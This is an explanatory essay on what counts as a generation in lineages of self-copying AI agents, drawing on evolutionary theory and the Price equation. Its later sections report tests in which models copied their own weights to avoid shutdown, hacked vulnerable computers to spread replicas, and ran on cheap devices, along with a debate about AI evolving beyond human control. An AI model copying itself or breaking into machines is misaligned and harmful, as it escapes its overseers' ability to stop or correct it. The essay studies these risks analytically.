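# Which events count as a generation in a self-copying AI agent lineage

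## What is a generation, and what does an AI agent pass on?

In biology, a generation is one step of descent, from parent to offspring. Biologists measure evolution in generations because a population's inherited make-up changes as offspring replace their parents. In most animals, a birth or hatching clearly marks each step.

An AI agent is a language model together with the code, instructions and stored files that let it do things such as open documents, run programs and send messages. Nearly all of this is stored on a disk. Anything with access to the disk, including the agent itself, can copy the files, edit some of them, or train the model further and save the result over the old version. These events produce either a changed agent or a second one, and they don't closely resemble births. A lineage is a chain or tree of agents, each of which started from the files or output of an earlier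 one. The number of generations in a lineage depends on which events we count.

### Four uses of the word

Companies that sell AI models speak of a new generation when they release a new model. The new model replaces the old one in the catalogue but need not descend from it. If a company trains the replacement from scratch, none of the numbers that make up the old model pass to the new one. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the word both ways. He begins with AI systems that help to design "the next generation of AIs", meaning the systems that come after them, and then defines a generation in his model as one design step, from a program to the successor that it proposes. The double use causes no confusion inside the model, because every step produces a descendant. But if a lineage copied itself two hundred times between one commercial release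 and the next, counting releases would not reveal the number of steps from parent to offspring.

Programmers who use evolutionary search use "generation" differently, to mean one cycle in which their software proposes a batch of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and makes a new batch from those. The generation count is the same for every candidate. If the software carries a good candidate over unchanged from the fifth cycle to the ninth, four generations have passed, even though that candidate may have left no offspring.

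The everyday sense of a generation, a cohort of people born at about the same time, is a poor guide to descent. Suppose an agent starts on Monday and copies itself on Tuesday, and both agents copy themselves on Friday. The two Friday copies are the same age, but one is one step from the Monday agent and the other is two steps away. Similarly, a person is one generation from her mother but doesn't share a generation number with everyone else alive. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that annual plants such as basil have generations that begin and end together, whereas among humans the notion applies to individuals and has no meaning for the population as a whole.

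From here on, "generation" without further comment means the step from parent to offspring.

### The parts of an agent

Take an imagined agent, Clerk, which files invoices for a small firm on a computer that the firm owns. It has five parts.

| Part | In Clerk | A file one can copy? | Outlasts a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers, set by training, that make up the model itself | one file of 16 gigabytes | Yes | Yes |
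| Scaffold: the program around the model that gives it tools, loops and access to files | a folder of code | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt: the standing instructions that the scaffold shows the model at the start of each session | a page of text | Yes | Yes |
| Memory: files that the agent writes and reads again in later sessions | a list of filing rules, such as "printer's bills go under marketing" | Yes | Yes |
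| Current context: the text that the model is working on now | this morning's invoices and the model's replies | Only if the scaffold saves it | No, unless the scaffold saves it |

The files are one thing and the running program another. An instance is one running agent, and the firm can start several instances of Clerk from a single set of files, or stop one and start it again. After a restart Clerk has its old weights, scaffold, prompt and memory. The context has gone, and with it anything that the model had worked out that morning and not written down. (Some scaffolds do save the context. Once the agent reads the saved transcript in later sessions, the transcript counts as memory.)

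So four of the five parts can pass to a copy unchanged. Whoever or whatever does the copying determines whether they do. The firm may duplicate the whole folder, or it may copy the weights, scaffold and prompt and give the new Clerk an empty memory. A change is heritable if it appears in the agent's descendants when something copies the agent. A new filing rule in Clerk's memory is therefore heritable if the firm duplicates the whole folder, but not if the new Clerk starts with an empty memory, even though the rule and the way Clerk acquired it are the same in both cases.

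Clerk is simpler than many real agents in that it holds its own weights. Many agents consist of a scaffold that sends text to a model on a company's servers. Copying such an agent duplicates the model's name and perhaps an access key. Parent and copy then run on the same weights, and neither has a file of them to pass on. If the company changes the model behind the name, every agent that uses it changes on the same day, and no agent inherits the change from another.

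### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short account of what a population needs in order to evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

1. Individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
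3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance).

The population will evolve as long as all three hold. Lewontin explicitly left the mechanism of inheritance open. The correlation may come from genes, from other material in the cell or from culture, so on that view a text file can carry inheritance as well as DNA can. The individuals don't have to be organisms either. He cites experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who put one molecule of RNA into a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore had an advantage only when the substance was present, and a filing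 rule's advantage may well depend on its environment too.

The third condition needs amending because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, offspring need not inherit fitness as long as they inherit the trait. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average. This is true even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals leave in that generation, so that fitness is not inherited. Lewontin's later formulations require only heritable variation in traits, and that is the version to apply to agents.

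Suppose the firm runs four instances of Clerk, each with its own memory file. There is variation once the files hold different numbers of rules. There are differences in fitness if the firm makes more copies of the instances that are best at filing, and these tend to have more rules. Inheritance depends on the copying procedure, particularly on whether the memory file is copied too.

### The Price equation

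Lewontin's conditions give no amounts. For those, evolutionary biologists turn to an equation by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, presented it as a first application, to genes, of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. In the notation most convenient here it reads:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)Δz]**

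The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of some trait in one parent, for instance the number of rules in its memory, and z̄ is the mean of z over all parents.
- Δz̄ is the mean of the trait among the offspring minus its mean among the parents. It is the evolutionary change that the equation accounts for.
- w is a parent's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the mean of w over all parents. The ratio w/w̄ is relative fitness: a parent with a value of 2 leaves twice as many offspring as the average.
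- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between one parent and its own offspring. If z′ is the mean of the trait among that parent's offspring, then Δz = z′ − z.
- E[ ] is the mean over all parents. Cov( , ) is the covariance, which is the mean of the product of two quantities minus the product of their means. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other.

(Notation varies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lets w stand for relative fitness from the start, and Harris writes f/⟨f⟩ for the same ratio.)

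A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the offspring mean, so that mean is E[(w/w̄)z′], which equals E[(w/w̄)z] + E[(w/w̄)Δz]. Subtracting the parents' mean, z̄, gives the change in the mean trait. Because relative fitness averages 1, E[(w/w̄)z] − z̄ is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait. The change is therefore that covariance plus E[(w/w̄)Δz], which is the equation.

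Gardner calls the covariance the selection term. It measures how strongly parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The other term, the transmission term, measures how much offspring differ from their own parents for any reason, from copying errors to deliberate redesign, and gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

The four instances of Clerk (A, B, C and D) have 2, 4, 6 and 8 rules. At the end of the month, the firm copies them according to how well they have filed and shuts the originals down. The copying script keeps at most seven rules, so D's copies lose one.

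| Agent | Rules (z) | Copies (w) | w/w̄ | Rules in each copy (z′) | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | none made | counts as 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 2 | 7 | −1 |

The mean number of rules is 5 and the mean number of copies is 2.

Selection: (0×2 + 1×4 + 1×6 + 2×8)/4 − 1×5 = 6.5 − 5 = **+1.5**

Transmission: (0 + 0 + 0 + 2×(−1))/4 = **−0.5**

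Total change: **+1**

Counting the rules directly gives the same result. The eight copies hold 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 rules, for a total of 48 and a mean of 6, up from 5.

A small change to the script shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose every copy starts with a standard memory file of five rules, whatever its parent had. The firm's preferences are unchanged, so the selection term is still +1.5. B's copies now have one rule more than their parent, C's have one fewer and D's each have three fewer, so the transmission term is (1 − 1 − 6)/4 = −1.5 and the mean stays at 5. The firm's selection has no effect on the number of rules in the next generation, because the copies do not inherit their parents' memory.

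Selection can leave a population's average unchanged even when offspring partly inherit the trait. Godfrey-Smith takes a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals vary in a trait, say wealth. Richer parents have more offspring, and their offspring tend to be richer than other parents' offspring. The heritability, which is the slope of the line that best predicts offspring's wealth from their parents', is 0.74. But offspring tend to be a little poorer than their own parents. In the equation, selection contributes about +0.11 and transmission about −0.11, so average wealth does not change. The case meets all of Lewontin's conditions, which make change likely but do not guarantee it.

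The Price equation is an identity, so it follows from the definitions of its terms, whatever the facts. Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions and defends it as a general definition of selection. That seems right, and a definition is about all we need here. The equation can't predict what Clerk's descendants will be like, but anyone who uses it must state which agents are the parents, which are the offspring, and which offspring belongs to which parent.

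### One history, several rates

The Price equation does not fix how far apart parents and offspring have to be, so it allows different definitions of a generation. Price suggested applying it to students who enter a course and students who complete it, although nobody is born. In *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* (2024), the equation covers any chosen stretch of time, and an individual that survives the stretch counts among its own offspring. If the firm had kept its four originals running alongside the copies, that convention would give them 1, 3, 3 and 5 offspring, and the mean would rise to 5.67 instead of 6. Harris moves the whole population forward one design step at a time, and a program that only proposes a copy of itself still produces a new generation.

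Godfrey-Smith argues that there is no shortest interval in which selection can act unless generations keep in step. If he is right, we can't avoid the choice by taking that interval when parents and offspring of all ages live side by side. Deaths alone can change a population between births. If the firm switches off A, for example, the mean number of rules goes from 5 to 6 even though no agent has reproduced. He is inclined to treat such culling as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient by itself.

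In his other example, every individual of types A and B splits into two of its own kind, A after one day and B after two. Both types double each generation, but A grows faster per day. Each type's daily growth factor λ is the solution to 1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x), where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. This gives 1 = 2/λ for A, so λ = 2, and 1 = 2/λ² for B, so λ = √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 A's and 32 B's after ten days. Selection has occurred, but counting offspring per individual would not show it.

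With agents, observers can disagree about what the steps are before anyone times them. Suppose one line of Clerk's descendants gains twelve rules in a month through twelve separate edits to its memory, and the firm copies it three times during that month. If each copy event is a generation, the line gained four rules per generation. If each edit is a generation, it gained one. If only a change to the weights counts, no generation passed and the rate is undefined. A claim that agents evolve faster or slower per generation than bacteria therefore means very little until its author says which event is the unit.

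Whether a change counts as selection can also depend on which events count as a generation. Suppose two Clerks each start with four rules. One adds two rules, and the firm then copies it three times. The other adds none and is copied once. The copies hold 6, 6, 6 and 4 rules, so the mean rises by 1.5, from 4 to 5.5. If only copying counts as a generation and each parent is recorded as it started, the parents are identical, so the selection term is zero and the whole rise is transmission. If the edit also counts as a generation, it adds 1 to the mean by transmission, and the copying then adds 0.5 by selection.

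## What must happen before an event counts as reproduction?

Biologists and philosophers of biology have proposed several tests for whether an event makes one thing the parent of another. The tests give the same result for a litter of mice but different results for viruses and for plants that spread by sending up shoots. An AI agent that copies itself has more in common with these viruses and plants than with mice.

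### Faithful copying

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for genes and anything else that might play the same part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A gene fits this definition, and so does a page in a photocopier. Dawkins listed three properties of replicators: longevity, fecundity (they give rise to many copies) and accuracy of copying. Longevity is a property of the type, since no single molecule of DNA lasts very long, but the sequence it carries can persist through its copies for millions of years.

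The philosopher David Hull kept the idea and explicitly required accurate copying. He defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact. He used "interactor" for the thing, usually an organism, whose interactions with its surroundings cause some replicators to leave more copies than others.

Clerk's files are excellent replicators, but the running agent isn't one, at least on Dawkins's view. Dawkins accepted the whole genome of an asexual organism as a replicator but never the organism itself, partly because an organism can't pass on changes in its own structure. An asexual stick insect that loses a leg still has six-legged offspring, but it does pass on a change in one of its genes. Similarly, Clerk's copies inherit changes to its stored files but not whatever the model worked out this morning and did not save.

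The biologist George Williams set a rough standard for copying accuracy in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted any hereditary information as a gene, in the evolutionary sense, if selection for or against it is several or many times stronger than its own rate of change. The definition doesn't mention DNA, so it can be applied to AI agents. Suppose Clerks with a rule about printer's bills leave 10 per cent more copies than Clerks without it. If copying garbles the rule one time in a hundred, the rule easily meets the standard. It doesn't if the firm has a model summarise the memory file before each copy and the summary drops the rule one time in five.

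The replicator test does not depend on what the copy can do. A backup of Clerk's folder on a disk in a drawer is a perfect replica, and so is a copy of the memory file with no model to read it.

### Parts of the parent, and the capacity to develop

The philosopher James Griesemer thinks this leaves out too much. He proposes the concept of a "reproducer" instead. A reproducer's offspring must contain parts that came from its parent, which he calls material overlap, and those parts must give it the capacity to develop. By "develop" he means acquire the ability to reproduce.

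Cell division meets both requirements. When a cell copies its DNA, each of the two new double strands keeps one strand of the old one. Dawkins concluded that the matter is unimportant, since a gene loses half its substance at each replication and only the information lasts. Griesemer can point to the half that stays, which he cares about because the transfer of matter is a physical causal link between parent and offspring. He has warned that if a theory of evolution leaves out all matter so that it can cover ideas and software as well as organisms, it may no longer explain how one thing causes another.

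Clerk fails the first demand because a computer copies the weights by setting the state of a second disk to match the first, without moving any material between them. But Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that some biological cases fail it too. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. The infected cell makes a DNA version of them and then produces new viral RNA from that, so a new virus need not contain any matter from the old one. A prion, which is a misfolded protein, makes normal proteins misfold in the same way without giving them any of its matter. Godfrey-Smith concluded that reproduction can be formal as well as material.

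Griesemer answers by treating the virus and its host cell as a hybrid that develops for a while as one system. That may work for viruses, but it helps less with Clerk, because the hybrid would be the agent plus its computer, and copying a folder doesn't give the firm a second computer.

The development requirement works better for agents than material overlap does. It rules out the lone memory file, which can't do anything until someone supplies a model and a scaffold. It also explains why the backup in the drawer is a doubtful case, because the folder has everything a new agent needs, but no new agent exists until something starts it. For agents, then, it seems right to drop material overlap and keep the requirement that the event produce something that can run and can become a parent itself, given the same help its parent had.

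### Reproduction as a matter of degree

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith gave up looking for a sharp boundary. He calls any collection of things that roughly meets Lewontin's conditions a Darwinian population in the minimal sense. These populations range from marginal cases to clear ones, in which selection can build complicated adaptations. Where a population falls in this range depends on factors such as how reliable inheritance is, how much variation there is, whether small differences between individuals make small differences to their success, and how much their success depends on their own traits rather than their location.

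He then sorted the things that reproduce into three kinds.

| Kind | What does the reproducing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Machinery inside the individual, whose parts do not reproduce in the same way by themselves | A bacterium |
| Collective | A whole whose parts can also reproduce | A human body, made of cells; at the margin, a herd of buffalo |
| Scaffolded | Machinery outside the individual | A virus, a chromosome |

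Collectives vary widely, so he scored them on three features: whether the line of descent narrows to a bottleneck (ideally a single cell) between generations, whether some parts specialise in reproduction, and how closely the parts depend on one another. Humans score high on all three. A buffalo herd that splits into two herds scores close to zero. A team of agents that the firm copies as a unit would be a collective, because each member could also be copied alone.

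### Is a copied agent scaffolded?

(The word needs care. A copy normally inherits the agent's own scaffold. Godfrey-Smith's scaffolding is the outside machinery that does the copying, and the copy does not inherit that.)

A virus gets its genes into a cell. The cell's ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, use the viral instructions to build viral proteins, and new viruses assemble from the parts. Many viruses carry instructions for an enzyme that copies their genes, but none brings its own ribosomes. When the firm copies Clerk, the operating system copies its files to another location and starts the program. Clerk did not build the operating system, disk or processor. Clerk is a scaffolded reproducer in Godfrey-Smith's classification, and it would still be one if it had issued the copy command itself.

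A virus's own contents set the host's machinery in motion, and Clerk's output does the same when Clerk issues the command, but if the firm issues it, Clerk looks more like the page in the photocopier. Dawkins would still call Clerk an *active* replicator as long as its nature affects its chance of being copied. A Clerk that the firm copies because it files well meets that condition, even though it takes no part in the copying.

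Every reproducer needs something from outside, as a bacterium needs sugar and warmth. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it inherits its copying machinery from its parent and passes it on. Clerk could come closer to this if its scaffold included the copying script, because its copies would then inherit the script and the script could vary among them, although the computer would still be external.

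None of this disqualifies Clerk from having offspring. Influenza viruses have ancestors and evolve drug resistance, even though cells do the copying. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey argues that reproduction of AI devices requires only that someone transfer the algorithms from the parents' devices to those of their children. He argues more broadly that outside structures, including cultural practices, can impose heritable differences in fitness on things that would not otherwise have them. Scaffolding does change who sets the terms of inheritance, since the firm can alter what every future Clerk inherits by editing one script.

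### Growth or reproduction?

Quaking aspens spread through their roots, which send up shoots some metres away that grow into trunks. After a few centuries, a single seed may have grown into a wood. Botanists call everything that grew from one fertilised seed a genet, and each shoot that could live separately a ramet. An aspen wood can therefore be one genet and thousands of ramets, so the number of trees depends on whether one counts genets or ramets.

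The ecologist Daniel Janzen took the first way of counting to its limit in *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* (1977). Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, so their seedlings are genetically identical to the parent. Janzen proposed that all the dandelions descended this way from one original seed make up a single evolutionary individual. That individual is like a large tree without a trunk, and a new dandelion in the next field is another part of it. He likewise counted the daughters that a female aphid bears without mating, and their daughters, as parts of one scattered individual.

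An ecologist who wants to know how many dandelions a meadow can support will count each plant. This count suits that purpose, and it treats every unfertilised seed as an offspring.

In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins reserved "reproduction" for a fresh start from a single cell and regarded spreading by broken-off lumps as growth. He imagined two seaweeds. One spreads when lumps break off and grow. Each lump contains cells from many cell lines, so a mutation in one cell ends up in a patch of the new plant. The other reproduces through single-celled spores, so a mutation in a spore ends up in every cell of the plant that grows from it. Selection can then act on differences between whole plants with the mutation and whole plants without it.

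These tests give different answers for some plants. A dandelion seed that forms without fertilisation is growth for Janzen, but it is reproduction for Dawkins because it still passes through a single cell. An aspen shoot comes from a group of root cells, which makes it growth for Janzen and close to growth for Dawkins, though a forester would count it as a separate tree.

Copying Clerk involves no cell, but each instance runs from one set of files, so if someone changes a line of the prompt before copying, the change is present throughout the new agent from the start. This is the property Dawkins cared about, and by his reasoning a copy event is reproduction. If we instead follow Janzen and say that a new individual begins only with a new combination of heritable material, any number of exact copies is growth.

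### A thousand identical instances

Suppose that the firm ends up with about a thousand identical instances of Clerk. It could have got them in several ways.

| How the thousand came about | Generations if each copy is an offspring | Generations if exact copying is growth |
|---|---|---|
| The firm makes 999 copies of the first agent | 1 | 0 |
| Every agent copies itself in each of ten rounds, giving 1,024 | Up to 10 | 0 |
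| Each new agent makes one copy, in a chain | 999 for the last | 0 |

The middle row uses "up to" because the count also depends on whether the copied agent is treated as new after each round. Biologists usually treat both cells as new when a bacterium divides, and under that convention all 1,024 agents are ten generations from the first. If the copied agent instead continues as the parent, then after ten rounds the first agent is still at generation zero, one agent is at generation ten, and the average is five.

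Fitness also depends on whether copies count as offspring or growth. For example, the firm might make a thousand instances of one version of Clerk and ten of another. If copies are offspring, the first version has left a hundred times as many as the second, but if they are growth, the two versions are individuals of different sizes and neither has reproduced.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in *The Pando Problem* (2025) using Pando, an aspen in Utah with some 47,000 stems that all come from one seed and share one root system. He argues that people apply to AI a sense of individuality based on humans, who each have one body and one mind. With an AI, the individual could be one conversation, the character the model presents across conversations, or the underlying weights, and a statement that is true of one may be false of the others. Kulveit was concerned with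 what an AI might identify with and try to protect, but the same ambiguity affects any count of parents and offspring.

In many cases, we can distinguish reproduction from growth by checking whether the new instance has heritable files of its own. If a thousand instances of an agent all read and write one shared memory file, a rule that one of them adds reaches the rest at their next session. No instance can pass on anything that the others can't, and shutting one down loses nothing heritable. Adding an instance therefore looks like growth, as when an aspen sends up a new stem from shared roots. If each instance has its own copy of the files, the copies can diverge, and the firm running them can then copy one and delete another with lasting effect. Adding an instance then looks like reproduction, even while the copies are still identical, because they can already vary independently.

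By this criterion, whether agents that send their text to a company's model count as separate individuals depends on the trait being selected. A thousand such agents may each have their own memory but share one set of weights. They are then separate individuals for selection on memory, but for anything in the weights they are like stems of a single plant.

### New variants and existing variation

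Applied to agents, Janzen's rule requires each reproductive event to produce something new. This is easily confused with a real requirement of natural selection, that the population contain heritable differences. Most bacterial divisions produce genetically identical cells, yet bacterial populations contain heritable differences and evolve by natural selection.

Heewook Lee, Patricia Foster and colleagues measured the mutation rate of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 2012. They passed many lines through repeated single-cell bottlenecks, so that selection would remove few harmful mutations, and then sequenced the genomes. The rate was about 0.001 mutations per genome per generation, which means that roughly 999 out of every thousand divisions produce no mutation.

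Microbiologists count a bacterial division as reproduction whether or not a mutation occurs. In the long-running experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, his laboratory moves one per cent of each *E. coli* population to fresh food every day, and the cells multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which the laboratory records as 6.6 generations without checking whether any particular cell mutated. If only divisions with a mutation counted, a generation would last about a thousand divisions.

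Yet no population goes long without new mutations. Each grows from about 5 million cells to 500 million in a day, which takes about 495 million divisions. At one mutation per thousand divisions, this produces about half a million new mutations a day, and selection requires only some of them, anywhere in the flask.

A population can have generations even without variation. Lenski founded each of his populations from a single clone, so the cells in a flask were practically identical at first and selection had nothing to act on. The cells still divided, and the generation count began on the first day.

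The reverse case, selection with exact copying, matters more for agents. Suppose the firm has 500 Clerks with the rule about printer's bills and 500 without. In each round, it replaces every Clerk that has the rule with two exact copies and every other Clerk with one. The share with the rule rises from a half to two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths. Selection acts in every round, although no copy differs from its parent. Exact copying helps, because the transmission term stays at zero and cancels none of the gain. Selection on this trait stops once every Clerk has the rule, because no variation is left. Since copying files introduces hardly any errors, new variants have to come from some other event.

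### Does it matter who chooses the parents?

In all these examples the firm decides which Clerks to copy. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders of pigeons and livestock, who similarly chose which animals to breed, and Lewontin's conditions do not include any requirement about who or what causes the differences in reproduction. Copying only has to depend on the agents' traits. If the firm copies whichever Clerk comes first in the alphabet, there will be generations but probably no selection for better filing.

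The choice of parents is at the centre of a dispute that ran through 2026. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*, warning about AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers argue that in ecosystem scenarios, even very simple replicating systems produce cheats and parasites. One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

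The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction, having drawn a similar one with Simon Friederich between domesticated and feral AI. But in a letter *PNAS* printed in July, he objects that AI evolution so far has been entirely domesticated. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as edging towards an ecosystem. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests, and that scores on those tests largely determine which agents become parents.

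Müller and colleagues argued that control is already looser than this suggests, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors favour different variants. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without any plan. He is right that having many selectors is different from having none. The harder case is a platform that automatically spreads whatever holds people's attention, possibly without anyone having looked at the trait that is spreading.

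His own criterion, human control over reproduction, can be met to varying degrees. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) go further in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, arguing that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from the rest.

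The two sides also disagree about whether breeding is safe. Farmers have mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which leave an animal as easy to control as before. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. That is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program only outputs moves and cannot copy files, however well it plays.

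In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they make an ecosystem possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders judged by outward traits for millennia and knew nothing of genetics. This is true, but a breeder can recover from a rare bad dog, and Müller and colleagues were worried about failures that nobody can reverse. Boudry argues more convincingly that a deceptive model would count as evolved only if its deceptions affected how many successors it left, and he sees no such feedback in current models.

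None of these disagreements affects the count. Boudry himself says that controlled breeding and blind evolution both satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions. A litter born in a kennel is as much a generation as one born to strays. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their checklist includes benchmarks, market performance and survival as sources of selection. They also want developers to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and modified models, which would supply much of the information needed to count generations.

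Boudry's reassurance, however, depends on the number of generations. He writes in one essay that a drive for self-preservation or dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection unless someone programmed it in, and in the other he writes of millions of rounds. He doesn't say which event counts as a round. If exact copying counts, a lineage could go through thousands of generations without changing. His argument depends on rounds in which agents differ and some leave more descendants because of those differences, and a lineage may go through far fewer of those.

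## Is an exact copy of the weights a generation?

An agent that can access its own weights and run commands can copy the weights file and start a second agent from the copy. Unless something goes wrong, the two files are identical, so copying adds no new variant to the population. Researchers have tested this kind of self-copying more than any other.

### What models have copied in tests

Tests of self-copying go back at least to 2024. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, credits Xudong Pan and colleagues with showing that year that an agent could copy its own weight file and start a new instance. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models in one study, and 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests agents for the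 abilities that autonomous replication requires.

In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI agents had spread across deliberately vulnerable computers. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the agents copied weights to each new machine and started replicas that could carry on the attack. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a run in which Qwen 3.6, a model with public weights, went from the United States to Canada, Finland and India. It left a working copy in each country and took about 50 minutes per successful hop. If each copy made the next, the one in India is three copy events from the original.

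The Decoder also reports a success rate that rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. That figure is for frontier models such as Claude, which run on their makers' servers, so an agent built on one has no file of its own weights to copy. The Slop's *AI can hack computers and clone itself*, from a newsroom run by AI, reports that these agents installed Qwen's weights instead. The source is weak, but the claim is consistent with what such agents can access. In terms of weights, a Claude agent that installs Qwen starts a Qwen lineage rather than adding a generation to its own.

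Anthropic published its own tests in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified version of the test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue, and think such a replicator might take days to double its numbers.

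The offspring can receive its weights from the parent or download them from a public website. In the second case, the parent and offspring have the same weights only because both got them from the same place, as with two agents that run on the same company's model.

Nobody seems to have documented a lineage of self-copying models outside a test. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that Anthropic says no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today. Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (31 October 2026) still places such systems in the future.

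### Five ways for a model to reproduce

Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University, wanted to know whether language models could meet a Darwinian definition of life, under which a living thing belongs to a self-sustaining system that can evolve by natural selection. He drops the usual requirement that the system be chemical. To answer the question, he compared five ways of reproducing to see which would let a line of models evolve.

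| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model from scratch | The text of the genome | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
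| Copy the weights with random changes | The weights | Changes made by the copying program | A file copy | Dies out, stops changing, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Days of computing on billions of word fragments | Copies the genome almost exactly but the knowledge only in part |
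| Copy the weights, then fine-tune the copy | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

Hintze did not run an experiment for the first row. He takes it from Pan and colleagues that the method works, and he argues for "cannot evolve" as follows:

1. Evolution needs heritable variation.
2. A copied weight file is identical to the original.
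3. Copying therefore produces no variation.
4. So a model that reproduces by copying its own file does not evolve.

He also argues that replicators will tend to end up in this position. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a parent that makes fewer of them leaves more offspring that work, and selection pushes the mutation rate down. In organisms, chance and the resources needed for greater accuracy stop the rate from falling to zero. A computer can copy a file perfectly using almost no resources, so a language model's mutation rate can reach zero.

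The first three steps are sound if they concern only the weights, but an agent's other files can change while the weights stay fixed. In one of Anthropic's tests, instances of a small Qwen model read notes left by their predecessors. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The notes, not the weights, carried this improvement from one generation to the next.

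The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, even for the weights, because selection can act on differences already in the population, as with the rule about printer's bills.

### Selection among exact copies

Suppose that a firm runs 100 agents on two versions of the weights. Ten agents run version A and 90 run version B. Over each period, one agent running A becomes three and one running B becomes two, and every copy is exact. After n periods, the share of agents running A is

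**10 × 3ⁿ / (10 × 3ⁿ + 90 × 2ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 9 × (2/3)ⁿ)**

| Periods | Agents running A | Agents running B | Share running A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 30 | 180 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 2,880 | 45.8% |
| 10 | 590,490 | 92,160 | 86.5% |

(A firm that lacks 680,000 computers can delete agents at random, which on average leaves the shares alone.)

Version A has gone from a small minority to a large majority by selection alone. If evolution means a change in a population's inherited make-up, this population has evolved.

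This can't continue for ever. If p is the share of agents running A, the gain in that share over the next period is p(1 − p)/(2 + p). The gain is about 4 percentage points at the start, peaks at about 10 when the share is near 45 per cent, and falls to zero as the last agents running B disappear.

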